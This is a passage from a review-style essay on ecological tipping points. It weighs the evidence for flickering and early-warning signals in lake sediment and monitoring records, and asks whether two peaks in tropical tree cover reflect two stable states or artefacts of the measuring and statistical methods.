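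They had also suspected that compaction could create a false warning. Older slices average over more years, which smooths out fluctuations, so variance might seem to grow towards the present. To test this, they simulated a lake that gradually grew richer in nutrients without an abrupt shift, and variance fell slightly. This is somewhat reassuring about the Erhai variance, but the simulation used weak disturbances and no sediment noise. It also treated the slices as equal steps without interpolating them to a yearly series, so it doesn't address the concern about interpolation.

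Compaction is a poor explanation for Erhai's falling autocorrelation, because recent sections are closer together in time than old ones, which should make autocorrelation rise towards the present. Reduced mixing of the sediment would fit better. As the lake grew richer in nutrients, low oxygen could have driven burrowing animals from the bottom. Later layers would then have stayed more distinct, raising variance and lowering autocorrelation. Neither Wang's abstract nor the later studies show that this happened at Erhai, but it would be worth checking before attributing the pattern to flickering.

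Taranu and colleagues also tried to measure flickering more directly, by estimating a threshold between the clear and eutrophic states of a simulated lake and counting every crossing. About half of the crossings had occurred by the time the lake reached its true tipping point. However, the method required many samples, and they used annual values to which they had not yet applied the effects of sediment mixing or compaction.

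### Lake Geneva's possible flickering

Because sliding windows worked poorly, Taranu and colleagues turned to autoregressive models whose coefficients change over time. At each point in the record, these models estimate the average around which the lake varies and how strongly it returns to that average after a disturbance. Their measure of return is close to zero when the lake recovers quickly and reaches 1 when it no longer tends to recover. For a simulated flickering lake, the main version of the method detected the change in the average, but its measure of return crossed 1 only after the true tipping point, too late to warn of the shift.

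Taranu and colleagues applied the method to Lake Geneva, a 310-metre-deep lake on the border between Switzerland and France. It became eutrophic between the 1960s and 1980s and then gradually recovered. Its mud has annual layers, which limits mixing. Researchers had used several cores to reconstruct, at a resolution of about two years, how much of the bottom water was low in oxygen. Taranu's team chose the record because it looked as if the lake might have flickered before the shift.

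The models show a change in the average and signs of instability around 1970, consistent with a critical transition. But they were not used to test whether the earlier ups and downs were visits to a second stable state. Winter weather is another possible explanation. A deep lake like Geneva mixes to the bottom only in unusually cold winters, so oxygen in the deep water can drop for several years and then recover, even without a second state.

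These models can also indicate instability in records that do not look like flickering. In Lake Anarry, a shallow Irish lake with a noisy record that did not look like flickering, the measure of return stayed close to 1 for most of the record. One version of the method detected a critical transition there only when the model made each value depend on three earlier ones instead of one. Taranu and colleagues recommend seeking several kinds of supporting evidence, including experiments, similar lakes and a plausible model of the mechanism.

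### What remains of the Erhai claim

The shift itself has the best support. Besides the comparison of equal and unequal samples, Doncaster and colleagues found statistically significant break points using a sequential t-test, which checks whether new values differ too much from the current average to belong to the same period. They say other studies corroborate these break points. A lasting change in the average appears in many consecutive samples, so it is easier to detect in sediment than a brief fluctuation.

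A simulation study by Asena, Perry and Wilmshurst (2026), *Information loss in palaeoecological data from process and observer error*, supports the same conclusion. They created 31 virtual cores, each covering 5,000 years and drawing on 200 possible species, then mixed the cores, sampled them at wider intervals and counted fewer fossils in each sample. Wider sampling degraded the data most, especially when combined with low counts.

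Asena and colleagues measured the damage with two statistics. Fisher Information responds to short-term variation, while principal curves summarise a whole community as a position along one curve and mainly follow its long-term trend. The principal curves were less affected by sparse samples and low counts. The study did not test variance or autocorrelation, but its results suggest that a core could preserve a lasting shift like Erhai's well while recording the fluctuations before it poorly.

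There is also some evidence of change before 2001 that doesn't depend on even spacing. Doncaster and colleagues took fifteen consecutive sections at a time and measured the disorder in their species lists. A set is perfectly ordered when the sections with fewer species contain only species that also occur in the richer ones. They checked whether disorder rose and fell with the diversity of the most recent section in each set. Their simulations suggested that this correlation would turn negative as slow-growing but strongly competitive species came to dominate, and positive again once fast-growing "weedy" species took over.

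In the diatoms and midges of Erhai and Lake Taibai, another Chinese lake that underwent a transition, the correlation turned from positive to negative up to three decades before the lakes' transitions. Lake Longgan, which had no such transition, served as the comparison. The result supports the idea that Erhai's community was already changing well before 2001. But it isn't evidence of flickering, because one set of species can gradually replace another without the lake switching back and forth.

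Wang, Dearing and Langdon (2022), in *Critical transitions in ecosystem state may be driven by coupled feedback mechanisms*, still treat Erhai as a case of a critical transition and explain it through feedbacks that reinforce one another. They may be right about the transition even if the lake never flickered. The increase in variance is a plausible warning sign, but more variable weather or interpolation could also have caused it. The case for flickering depends mostly on the fall in autocorrelation, the indicator most easily distorted by sampling, mixing and interpolation. Stronger evidence would be a run of well-dated samples showing that the lake turned eutrophic, recovered and turned eutrophic again before 2001. But the samples are one to two years apart, so the core could easily miss or blur a eutrophic spell that lasted a single summer.

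## Lakes observed directly, including some that switch without collapsing

Observers can easily see turbid spells that are too short to register in a sediment core. Lake Krankesjön in southern Sweden is at most 3.2 metres deep, and observers have recorded its clarity, plants and plant-eating birds since the 1920s. It has lost and regained its underwater plants twice since then.

### Lakes that keep switching

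*Combining Limnology and Palaeolimnology to Investigate Recent Regime Shifts* (Randsalu-Wendrup, Conley and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs the lake's history from these reports and later monitoring. Dense beds of stoneworts grew there in the 1920s. Plants disappeared briefly in the mid-1940s, were back by 1948 and had gone again by 1975. The water then stayed turbid for about a decade. Plants began to return around 1984, and the lake was clear from the late 1980s, apart from unstable periods in 1997, 1999 and 2011–12. The nutrient supply from the surrounding land seems to have changed very little throughout.

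The lake was clear again by 1990, but an ecologist reviewing its history in 1980 could reasonably have concluded that it had flickered and then collapsed. By then it had gone through one brief turbid spell, a long recovery and a second turbid spell that was already longer than the first.

Randsalu-Wendrup and colleagues also took a sediment core to check whether it recorded the changes people had observed. In the monitoring data, underwater visibility fell from about a metre to less than half a metre within a year or two, and took four or five years to recover. The diatoms in the core changed only once, around 1978, and did not change back when the water cleared. Coarse sampling can't fully explain this mismatch, because the samples were about three years apart and the turbid period lasted about ten. The diatoms may have been responding mainly to a slow build-up of nutrients. Anyone with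 only the core would have reported a single lasting shift, which is a reason for caution about Lake Erhai, where the evidence also comes from diatoms.

Lake Tåkern, also in southern Sweden, had been clear for 30 years when it turned turbid between 1995 and 1997. *Shifts between clear and turbid states in a shallow lake* (2004) notes that it had switched before, for reasons that are not well understood. Hargeby, Jonzén and Blindow studied 25 years of water chemistry in *Does a long-term oscillation in nitrogen concentration reflect climate impact* (2006) and found that organic nitrogen had risen and fallen in an eight-year cycle before the shift. The cycle followed a North Atlantic weather pattern three years later. They suggest that harsh winters killed fish, which affected the plants for several years, and that low plant growth had weakened the clear state by the time of the shift. This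 is plausible, but 25 years contain only about three such cycles, which is not many for a comparison with another slowly varying series.

The upper of New Zealand's two Tomahawk Lagoons switched repeatedly between plants and algae in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Ecological Assessment of Lake Tuakitoto and Tomahawk Lagoon*, Kelly, Schallenberg and Waters (2023) attribute the switches mainly to nutrients and suspended sediment washing in from streams, and say that grazing by black swans can contribute. Both lagoons now have occasional algal blooms and breach water quality guidelines. But Kelly and colleagues still discuss how to manage shifts between clear and turbid water there, so the upper lagoon may never have settled in one state.

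### Seven-year cycles

In most lakes the switches come at irregular intervals. In *A Theory for Cyclic Shifts between Alternative States in Shallow Lakes*, van Nes, Rip and Scheffer (2007) take this as a sign that chance events outside the lake, such as changes in water level, cause the switches. In Botshol in the Netherlands and Alderfen Broad in England, the plants come and go more regularly, about every seven years.

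van Nes and colleagues propose that the plants bring about their own collapse. Plants keep the water clear, so the water that flows out carries little phosphorus with it and more of the phosphorus stays in the lake. Dead plants also pile up on the bottom and use up oxygen as they rot, which can release phosphorus from the sediment. Either process slowly enriches the lake until the plants die back. Without plants, phosphorus gradually falls until they can return. In Botshol, they seem to disappear at about 0.04 milligrams of phosphorus per litre and to return at about 0.02.

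The team simulated each process separately. Retained phosphorus alone produced a cycle of about 27 years, and rotting plants produced one of almost five years, which is much closer to the real cycle. But the team had to choose some of the models' values themselves, partly so that cycles would occur. The Botshol data cover 17 years, or about two and a half cycles, and a regular outside influence could also explain them.

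If the theory is right, neither state of such a lake is stable in the long run, because each creates the conditions that end it. Phosphorus in the water is then part of the system rather than an outside driver, and the lake would keep switching even without noise. This switching is not what ecologists mean by flickering as a warning. In the theory, adding more nutrients from outside hardly changes the cycles until they stop and the lake stays turbid, so a manager who watched only the cycles would have little warning.

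The lengths of a lake's spells in each state should show whether its switching is driven by noise or follows a regular cycle. Noise makes the lengths very uneven, whereas in a regular cycle they are nearly equal. Telling the two apart requires many spells, and the record for Krankesjön contains only one clear spell with a known beginning and end, from about 1948 to the mid-1970s.

Both explanations may apply there. Phosphorus in the water has tended to rise since 1990, while the lake was clear, as the theory of internal enrichment predicts. The water level was also unusually high just before the plants vanished in 1975. A slow build-up could have weakened the clear state until an ordinary disturbance was enough to end it.

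### Adding bass to a lake

In lakes like these, researchers have to work out the cause of a shift afterwards, but Carpenter and colleagues set out to cause one in the experiment they describe in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). They gradually added largemouth bass to Peter Lake, which small sunfish had dominated, and monitored neighbouring Paul Lake as a reference. Adult bass eat sunfish, while sunfish eat young bass and compete with them for food. Either species can therefore keep the other scarce, which gives the lake two possible states.

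Adding the bass slowly was essential. Over three years, the rest of the food web had time to adjust to each addition, so the stocking acted as a gradual driver. Releasing all the bass at once would have pushed the lake directly into the other stable state without warning.

The team tested for slower recovery from disturbances and for rising variance. Warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before the food web finished changing. This is some of the best evidence that such signals can appear in a whole lake. However, the food web was already reorganising when they appeared, so a manager who wanted to stop the transition might have had less than a year.

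The experiment was also not designed to measure how often the indicators give false alarms. Even an indicator that gives false alarms in half of all stable lakes would have a 50% chance of giving none in a single reference lake.

### Nine hundred lakes, averaged over years

A few well-studied lakes can't show how common it is for lakes to have two alternative states. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) looked for such states in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States, using 2,986 summer averages of phosphorus, nitrogen and chlorophyll-a, a pigment that shows how much algae the water contains.

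A lake may have much more algae one summer than the next at the same nutrient level, because of the weather or fish numbers. Davidson and colleagues averaged each lake's measurements over up to five years to even this out. If each nutrient level has only one state, nutrients should predict chlorophyll better as more years are averaged. If there are two states and lakes stay in each for years, averaging should leave two separate groups that no single line can fit.

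As diagnostic tests, they calculated how much of the variation in chlorophyll the nutrients explained, and checked whether the distributions of the model's errors and of the chlorophyll values each had two peaks. In simulated data with two states, averaging over longer periods did not improve the predictions but made the two peaks clearer.

The real lakes behaved like the simulated lakes with one state. Nutrients explained more than 80% of the variation in the five-year averages, and neither the errors nor the chlorophyll values had a distribution with two peaks. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the theory of alternative stable states "does not stand the test of time".

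They also question the evidence from fish removals. They write that where nutrients remain high, lakes cleared by removing fish typically drift back to turbid water within five to ten years. Scheffer had claimed a lasting effect only for lakes where nutrients were not too high, so the two sides may differ mostly over how many lakes meet that condition. Still, a lake with a stable clear state would not be expected to return gradually to turbid water over several years.

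The survey is much weaker evidence about flickering, because averaging can hide it. If a lake were equally likely to be clear or turbid each summer, regardless of the summer before, it would stay in each state for two summers on average, and only one in sixteen five-year periods would be entirely clear or entirely turbid. Averages for the other periods would mix the two states. In the main two-state simulation, lakes either stayed in one state or changed partway through their record. When Davidson and colleagues simulated occasional unstable periods in a second state, the results looked most like those for lakes with only one state. The survey therefore counts against long-lasting second states in most of these lakes, but brief periods in a second state could have gone undetected.

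Phosphorus in the water is also an awkward measure of the driver, because it partly depends on the state of the lake. In Krankesjön it rose sharply around the time the plants disappeared and was lower again after the lake cleared. Such a lake has more phosphorus and more algae when it is turbid than when it is clear, so a single line relating algae to phosphorus could fit both states. The amount of phosphorus entering from the land would be a better measure, but it is harder to obtain.

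This doesn't explain why the chlorophyll values had only one peak. The lakes had very different nutrient levels, which could have blurred two peaks together. Davidson and colleagues repeated the analysis for a narrower range of nutrients and still found no second peak, although only 27 lakes in that range had five-year averages. Their main simulation also gave turbid lakes more than three times as much chlorophyll as clear ones at the same nutrient level, and a smaller difference would be harder to detect.

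In a conference abstract from the same year, Davidson and Sayer added sediment records from three shallow lakes. The records showed decades of gradual biological change before the plants were lost, with no clear sign of a sudden shift. This is useful evidence of a slow decline, but the core from Krankesjön also did not show a recovery that people had observed directly.

Davidson and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2023), published a week after the survey, fixed rounding errors in a table describing the lakes. The wider disagreement continues, and Paige and colleagues still favoured the two-state account in 2026.

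### Indicators in five monitored waters

Even if some lakes have two states, the indicators may not work on ordinary monitoring data. In 2016, Alena Gsell, Annette Janssen and colleagues at the Netherlands Institute of Ecology tested four indicators on five freshwater systems that had each undergone a well-studied shift. None of the four had good predictive value, according to Wageningen University's magazine, Resource. Some signals appeared before some of the shifts, but they were ambiguous.

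Gsell thought that more frequent measurements might help, since the data came from weekly or fortnightly samples and newer equipment can measure every hour. Hourly data should make it easier to see how quickly a lake recovers from a small disturbance. They would help less with flickering in a lake that switches once a decade, like Krankesjön, because measuring more often would not record more switches.

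Scheffer told Resource that he had already reached the same conclusion. He said researchers can never predict a shift, because chance plays a part, but they can measure whether a system is becoming more or less resilient. His group had therefore stopped calling the measurements "early warning signals" and now called them "indicators of resilience". He had also pointed out in 2015 that a change in temperature can slow a system's recovery without making the system more fragile.

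The narrower claim fits the theory better, but it is harder to test, because a lake that scores low on resilience and never collapses doesn't refute it. Researchers would have to follow many lakes and check whether low-scoring lakes collapse more often than the rest.

### Records chosen because they ended in collapse

All five of Gsell's systems had shifted, and so had most of the lakes and climates in which researchers first looked for warnings. Boettiger and Hastings explain why this is a problem in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). Their title refers to an error in a criminal trial. The prosecution argued that because a random innocent person was very unlikely to match a detailed description of the culprit, the defendant, who did match, was almost certainly guilty. But in a large enough city, several innocent people may fit even a very detailed description. The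 California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

Even if most collapsed lakes flickered first, it doesn't follow that most flickering lakes will collapse. The proportion that will collapse depends on how common collapse is and on how many lakes that don't collapse also flicker.

Nobody has measured these rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ecologists follow 1,000 shallow lakes for twenty years, and 50 of them turn turbid for good. Flickering occurs in 80% of the lakes that collapse and in 10% of those that don't. That makes 40 flickering lakes that collapse and 95 that do not. The probability that a flickering lake will collapse is

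P(collapse | flickering) = 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

A researcher who studied only the 50 collapsed lakes would find flickering in 40 of them and might call it a reliable warning, although 70% of the alarms were false. The signal would still be useful, since the risk of collapse is 30% for a lake that flickers and only about 1% for one that doesn't. But these risks depend heavily on the invented rates. If only 10 lakes in 1,000 collapsed, a flickering lake would have about a 7% chance of collapse. If 50 collapsed but only 2% of the others flickered, the chance would be 68%.

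Lakes like Krankesjön can't supply the missing rates, because they have the opposite bias. Ecologists write about them because they keep switching. A similar lake that had switched twice and then stayed turbid would probably appear in the literature as a collapse. An unbiased estimate needs lakes chosen before anyone knew whether they would collapse. The Danish and American survey comes closer, but its longest records cover about twenty years, which is shorter than the one complete clear spell at Krankesjön.

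Choosing records by how they end can also create false signals of slowing down. A lake whose driver never changes will occasionally cross the ridge by chance, which takes a run of pushes in the same direction. When the noise is weak and additive, the most likely path up to the ridge is the downhill path in reverse, at a rate of +V′(x) instead of −V′(x). The measurements therefore climb steadily away from the valley floor just before a chance crossing. Variance and autocorrelation will tend to rise in a window that ends at the crossing, even though the valley has not changed.

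In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings extend this to any unusually large deviation, including one after which the system returns to its original state. Choosing the most dramatic stretch of a long record can therefore mislead in the same way as choosing a collapse.

*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) proposes a way to estimate error rates when only one record is available. The method fits two models to the record, one in which the system's stability stays the same and one in which it declines. It then simulates 500 series from each model, fits both models to every series and compares how much better the declining model fits. If the results from the two sets overlap heavily, the record is too short or too noisy to distinguish a stable system from one that is losing stability. Moving the threshold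 for an alarm then shows how many extra false alarms a researcher must accept to miss fewer collapses.

In published tests, the error rates of common indicators such as variance could be severe even under favourable assumptions. Comparing the fitted models directly did better. But both models describe a system near a single stable state, so the published error rates don't apply to flickering. A comparable test for a lake like Krankesjön would simulate one lake that switches under a constant driver and another whose clear state is gradually weakening, then check whether a century of observations is enough to tell them apart.

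## Two peaks in tropical tree cover

A tropical forest may take centuries to turn into savanna (grassland with scattered trees) and back. The main satellite record of tree cover begins only in 2000, so nobody can follow one patch of land long enough to see whether it flickers. But satellites can measure millions of patches at once, some forest and some savanna, and researchers use these measurements as a substitute for the history of a single patch.

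### Forest and savanna under the same rainfall

Two papers in the same issue of *Science* made this case for the tropics as a whole. *Global Resilience of Tropical Forest and Savanna to Critical Transitions* (Hirota and colleagues, 2011) uses tree-cover estimates from MODIS, a NASA satellite instrument, for one-square-kilometre blocks in Africa, Australia and South America. The blocks fell into three groups: nearly treeless land, savanna with about 20% tree cover, and forest with about 80%. Blocks with roughly 5% or 60% cover were rare.

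The typical tree cover of savanna and of forest hardly changed over a wide range of rainfall. Instead, as rainfall increased, more of the blocks were forest and fewer were savanna. If trees responded smoothly to rain, savannas would get steadily denser in wetter places until they became forest.

The other paper, *The Global Extent and Determinants of Savanna and Forest* (Staver, Archibald and Levin, 2011), combined the MODIS estimates with data on rainfall, dry seasons, soil and fire, and left out cropland and converted pasture. In Africa and South America, it found two peaks in tree cover where 1,000 to 2,500 millimetres of rain fall a year. There was no closed forest in drier places and only closed forest in wetter ones. The paper found no treeless peak, most likely because it excluded areas of bare soil, according to *Tropical tree cover in a heterogeneous environment* (2019). The number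 of peaks therefore depends partly on which places researchers include.

Australia had savanna in places wet enough for forest elsewhere. Staver and colleagues attribute this to the monsoon, which concentrates the rain in a few months. Forest hardly occurred anywhere with a dry season longer than about seven months, and Australia's moderately wet regions all have long dry seasons. Dry-season length is therefore a second driver that could create two peaks in tree cover by itself, so Staver and colleagues looked separately at places with moderate rainfall and short dry seasons. Savanna and forest were both common there, and soil texture did not explain which places had which.

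Fire explains the two peaks. Savanna grass carries fire, and fire keeps trees from taking over. Tree cover has little effect on the spread of fire until it reaches about 45–50%, when the grass becomes too patchy to burn across. *Fire forbids fifty-fifty forest* (2018) notes that very little land burns in African and South American landscapes with more than 40% tree cover. Each state can therefore maintain itself, as plants and algae do in a shallow lake. An earlier model by Staver and colleagues (2011) showed that this feedback can produce two stable states under the same conditions. In the model, the chance of a sapling growing into a tree changes steeply with the amount of grass.

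In the satellite data, fire occurred throughout the savannas, and forest was more common where there was no fire. The contrast was weaker in South America, where forests burn more often. This pattern alone can't show that fire keeps the trees away, because land that is open for other reasons, such as past clearing, also grows grass and burns. Burning experiments are better evidence, and Staver and colleagues cite several in which fire maintained savanna where the climate could support forest.

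### Reading resilience from a map

Hirota and colleagues also used the map to estimate how easily each state would give way to another. For each level of rainfall, they turned the distribution of tree cover into a potential, the landscape of valleys and ridges, and measured the width of each valley. They also calculated what share of the blocks with that rainfall were forest, and considered a forest fragile if most places with its rainfall were savanna. On this measure, forest in the central-eastern and southeastern Amazon has low resilience.

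This reasoning assumes that the land has had time to reach a balance between gains and losses of forest. Suppose a savanna patch has a chance a of becoming forest each year, and a forest patch has a chance b of becoming savanna. The proportion of forest then settles at

F = a / (a + b)

In a landscape where savanna lasts 200 years on average and forest lasts 600, F is 75%. F is also 75% in a second landscape where both last ten times as long. But after a change in climate, the first landscape moves about two-thirds of the way to its new balance in 150 years, while the second takes 1,500 years to move as far, so a map of the second would mostly reflect an earlier climate.

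*Tipping points in tropical tree cover* (2014) shows that the direction of past change can bias the relationship between tree cover and the environment in this way. Staver and colleagues write that some savannas that are now wet enough for forest probably began in drier periods. If so, the forests near them may look less resilient than they are. One of Paige and colleagues' conditions for using many places to represent one place over time was that the places had had time to settle. That condition may be the hardest for trees to meet.

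Hirota and colleagues point out two other limits. The blocks within a rainfall band differ in soil, terrain, variability of rainfall and human pressure, and these differences widen the range of rainfall over which several states seem possible. Trees also increase rainfall in some regions, so a forest might look safe because it gets plenty of rain, even though that rain would decline if the forest shrank.

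### How to count peaks

Judging peaks by eye is unreliable, because they can appear or vanish when a histogram's bars change width. Statisticians can check for peaks in several ways. To see how these work, suppose ten sites with the same rainfall have tree cover of 12, 16, 20, 24, 28, 72, 76, 80, 84 and 88%.

A kernel density estimate replaces each measurement with a small bell curve and adds the curves together:

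f(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here n is the number of sites, xᵢ the cover at site i, K the bell curve and h the bandwidth, which sets the width of each bell. *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system* (2024) follows Hirota and colleagues in using Silverman's rule of thumb, h = 1.06σn^(−1/5), where σ is the standard deviation of the data. For the ten sites, σ is 32.2 and h is 21.5. The resulting curve has two peaks but dips by only about a fifth between them. At h = 30 the peaks merge into one, and at h = 1 every site has its own peak. Silverman's rule suits data with a single bell-shaped peak, so it tends to oversmooth data that have two.

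The researcher also has to decide which bumps are too small to count. The Amazon study ignored peaks below a certain height and used intermediate settings, which gave thresholds closest to those already published. This makes the results easier to compare, but their agreement with the published values is weak independent confirmation. Transforming the data can also add or remove a peak, because stretching part of the scale lowers the density there. Hirota and colleagues applied an arcsine transformation to the percentages in their histograms.

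The dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan published in 1985, needs no bandwidth. It uses the cumulative curve, the proportion of sites at or below each level of tree cover. If the distribution has only one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the curve of this shape that lies closest to the observed one, and the dip is the largest vertical distance between the two curves.

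For the ten sites, the cumulative curve reaches 0.5 at 28% cover, stays flat until 72% and then rises to 1. A single-peaked curve can't rise steeply, level off and rise steeply again. The closest one rises steadily from 0.317 to 0.683 across the gap, which leaves a dip of 0.183. To judge whether that is large, the researcher draws many sets of ten values from a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely. Fewer than one set in twenty has a dip this big. This is evidence against a single peak, but the test doesn't show how many peaks there are or where they lie. It can also miss a second peak that is small or close to the first.

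A mixture model treats the data as a blend of bell curves, each with its own mean, width and share of the sites. More curves always fit at least as well, so researchers penalise the extra ones, often with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting model, and k is the number of values to estimate. A lower score is better. One bell curve has two such values, a mean and a width, and scores 101.4 on the ten sites. Two curves have five values and score 88.4, so two curves are better by this criterion.

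This method assumes that the groups are bell-shaped. Tree cover cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a single group near either end is often lopsided, and the model may need two curves to describe it. Two curves can also add up to a single peak. If they have equal shares and the same width, they do so unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

In their usual forms, the dip test and the BIC treat the sites as independent. Neighbouring satellite pixels often belong to the same forest, so a million pixels contain far less information than a million separate sites. If each of the ten sites appeared ten times in the data, the BIC difference in favour of two curves would grow from 13 points to 185 without any new evidence. With a million pixels, even a tiny dip becomes statistically significant, including one that the measuring method created.

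### Gaps from the measuring method

MODIS records light reflected from the ground, and a statistical model converts the readings into a percentage of tree cover. The model is a classification and regression tree (CART), which sorts pixels into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reflected red light exceeds some value. In the simplest version, every pixel in a group gets the same estimate, so a CART with four final groups could turn a smooth range of tree cover into four values.

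In *Analysis of stable states in global savannas*, Hanan, Tredennick and colleagues (2013) simulated tree cover and satellite readings. They showed that a classification and regression tree (CART) could introduce gaps in the distribution of tree cover that were not in the simulated landscape. They argued that this could produce the gaps that others had taken as evidence of alternative stable states.

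Staver and Hansen (2015) replied to the paper in a comment. Hansen had helped develop the MODIS product. They objected that the simulated CART had only 9 nodes, whereas the real one has 109 and can produce much finer gradations. They also examined the errors in the real product and concluded that calibration bias did not explain the scarcity of intermediate tree cover. But they found that the product could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 10 percentage points, and they advised against using it to look for multiple peaks below about 20–30% cover.

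The reply therefore supports the gap between savanna and forest but undermines the one between savanna and treeless land, which Hirota and colleagues had placed at 5% tree cover. It also casts doubt on some of the peaks in *Tree cover in Central Africa*. That paper found four peaks in the MODIS data for the region and used them to define four types of vegetation, two of which have no more than 28% tree cover.

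Hanan and colleagues (2015) accepted several of these points but still doubted that a method that divides data into groups should be used to test for gaps. In *MODIS VCF should not be used to detect discontinuities in tree cover*, Gerard, Hooftman and colleagues (2017) raised a new objection, to the data used to train the CART. The product's developers had classified 30-metre pixels from another satellite as having 0, 25, 50 or 80% tree cover. They then averaged these classes over areas 250 or 500 metres across to get the training values.

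The boundary between the upper two classes is at 60% cover. If every small pixel in an area has 59% cover, the training value is 50%, but if every pixel has 62%, it is 80%, so a real difference of 3 points becomes one of 30. This distortion is smaller in areas that mix dense and sparse trees, but Gerard and colleagues found that the errors cancel only when the mix is symmetrical. In their simulations, the method produced gaps at 8–18%, 33–45% and 55–75% cover, the last of which overlaps with the gap between savanna and forest.

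They also found that on real land in Zambia, a CART trained on unrounded values reproduced the continuous range of tree cover, while the standard product gave too few values near 10% and 40%. Their evidence from the Americas for a false gap near 60% was weaker, and they called it inconclusive. So the method could have created or deepened the gap between savanna and forest, but nobody has shown that it explains the whole gap.

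*Amazonian forest-savanna bistability and human impact* (2017) recommends checking the two peaks by measuring the vegetation another way. Yin, Dekker and colleagues had already done this for West Africa in *Bimodality of woody cover and biomass across the precipitation gradient* (2014), and found two peaks in biomass (the weight of living vegetation) as well as in tree cover. The peaks are therefore less likely to be only a product of the tree-cover method, provided that the biomass map doesn't have similar problems. Modellers still start from the two peaks, as in *Spatial modeling of forest-savanna bistability* (2026).

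### Two peaks without two stable states

Even if the peaks are real, they may not be stable states. Yin and colleagues compared their data with a vegetation model that included fire, and concluded that only some of the savanna looked stable. The rest seemed to be changing slowly and could eventually become forest, but a single survey would count both kinds as savanna.

De Michele and Accatino (2014), in *Tree Cover Bimodality in Savannas and Forests*, showed that random fires can produce two peaks without two stable states. In their simplest model, T is the fraction of the ground that trees cover, and it changes each year according to one of two rules:

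without fire: T becomes 0.73T + 0.15

with fire: T becomes 0.42T + 0.15

The 0.15 represents new seedlings. Cover would settle at 0.56 without fire and at 0.26 with a fire every year. Fire is certain when cover is below 0.159 and impossible when it is above 0.565, and its probability falls linearly in between.

At a cover of 0.56, the chance of a fire is only about 2.5% a year, so the patch typically goes decades without burning. A single fire reduces cover to 0.38 and raises the next year's chance of fire to about 45%. Further fires often follow and reduce cover towards 0.26, where the chance is about 75%. The patch can then recover only if no fire occurs for several years. In a simulation of 5,000 years, fires occurred in about 70% of years, and the calculated long-run distribution of tree cover had two peaks.

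Averaging over the two rules shows why this isn't ordinary bistability. If P is the chance of fire at cover T, the expected change in a year is

0.15 − T(0.27 + 0.31P)

This is zero only at about 0.34, between the two peaks. The peaks exist because fire either happens or doesn't, and because recent fires make another fire more likely. De Michele and Accatino conclude that a shift between savanna and forest can be sharp without being catastrophic.

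A weakness of this example is that its upper peak is at 56% cover, close to the level that is rare on the satellite maps. The next example is closer to a satellite survey. It simulates 1,000 separate sites, each with its own values for seedlings and for the effects of fire, and samples all of them in the same year. After the first century, which the starting conditions might have influenced, tree cover has two peaks in every year sampled. But some of the spread between peaks may come from differences among the sites. Two peaks also appear only for some choices of values, so the model shows that the explanation is possible but does not show that it is correct for real forests.

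Another possibility is that a system has only one stable state but sometimes gets stuck away from it. Abbott and Dakos (2020), in *Mapping the distinct origins of bimodality in a classic model*, studied this with a standard model of two competing species. In one version, each species can exclude the other, so there are two stable states. In another, the species coexist in a single stable state, but random disturbances occasionally leave one of them nearly extinct.

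In the second version, the rare species always recovers, but it can take a long time. In one example, it grows by about 3–4.5% per time unit when it is scarce, so it needs 15 to 25 units to double, while the common species stays near its maximum. This state is called a saddle point because it attracts the system from some directions and repels it in others, much as a ball rolls down to the middle of a saddle and then off the side. If a system often comes near a saddle point and leaves slowly, its distribution will have a second peak there.

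Abbott and Dakos ran 50 simulations for each of 2,500 combinations of competition and noise, fitted mixture models with one to five bell curves, and chose among them with the BIC. Two peaks tended to appear at similar, intermediate noise levels whether there were one or two stable states, so the amount of noise needed to produce them was not the useful test Abbott and Dakos had hoped for. The number of peaks varied more from run to run with one stable state, but the difference was too small for a diagnosis. Because these simulations were time series, even a long series from one forest would not by itself rule out a saddle.

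Similarly, a patch of tropical land with few seeds nearby might stay open for decades after a severe fire, even if forest were its only stable state. The competition model doesn't show that this happens, but it gives a reason not to assume that every common condition is stable.

### Places that change at different times

Two peaks can also appear for a while when every place is moving towards the same final state. Öcal, Sukys and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Transient Bimodality*, describe the process with three stages: an initial state, a transition and a final state. Each individual spends a random time τ₁ in the initial state and a random time τ₂ in transition. Two peaks appear if, at some moment, many individuals have not yet left and many others have already arrived, with few in between. Roughly, this requires

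σ(τ₁) ≳ mean of τ₂

The spread in departure times has to be at least about as large as the average crossing time. The average departure time doesn't matter, because delaying every departure equally only delays the two peaks. The criterion is approximate and doesn't show how long the peaks will last.

In one of their examples, departure times average 16 units with a standard deviation of 8, and crossing takes 2 units on average. When half of the individuals have left, about 39% of the total have arrived and only about 11% are still crossing. In their other example, departure times have a standard deviation of 2 and crossing takes 9 units. When half have left, most of them are still crossing, and two separate peaks never form.

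When researchers add galactose, a sugar, to yeast, some cells switch on the genes for using it sooner than others. For a time, the population contains cells with low and high levels of the proteins these genes encode, and few with levels in between. A survey at that moment could suggest two stable types of cell, although the cells with low levels are still changing into the other type.

Öcal and colleagues also analysed a simulated population that loses its members one at a time until none are left. Its potential has a single low point, but the distribution of population sizes across runs can still have two peaks during the decline. The peaks are clearest when the losses start slowly and speed up, because runs then differ greatly in when they reach the fast stage. When the last few losses are very slow, the runs bunch together near the end and the second peak doesn't form.

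They say the relevance of their work to ecology is still unknown, but the same arithmetic could apply to tree cover. Suppose a wetter climate or less burning has made forest the only stable state across a region. Some savanna patches might avoid fire long enough to start filling with trees in the first decade, and others only after a century. If the canopy then closes within about twenty years, a map could show savanna and forest with little in between until the last patches change. This would happen without flickering, because each patch would change from savanna to forest only once.

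### Following the same places

Tracking the same patches over time would distinguish some of these explanations. If forest is the only remaining stable state, nearly all changes should be from savanna to forest. If there are two stable states and noise causes the switching, patches should change in both directions while the climate stays the same. A patch that always returns to forest after a fire, however slowly, would suggest that its open condition was temporary.

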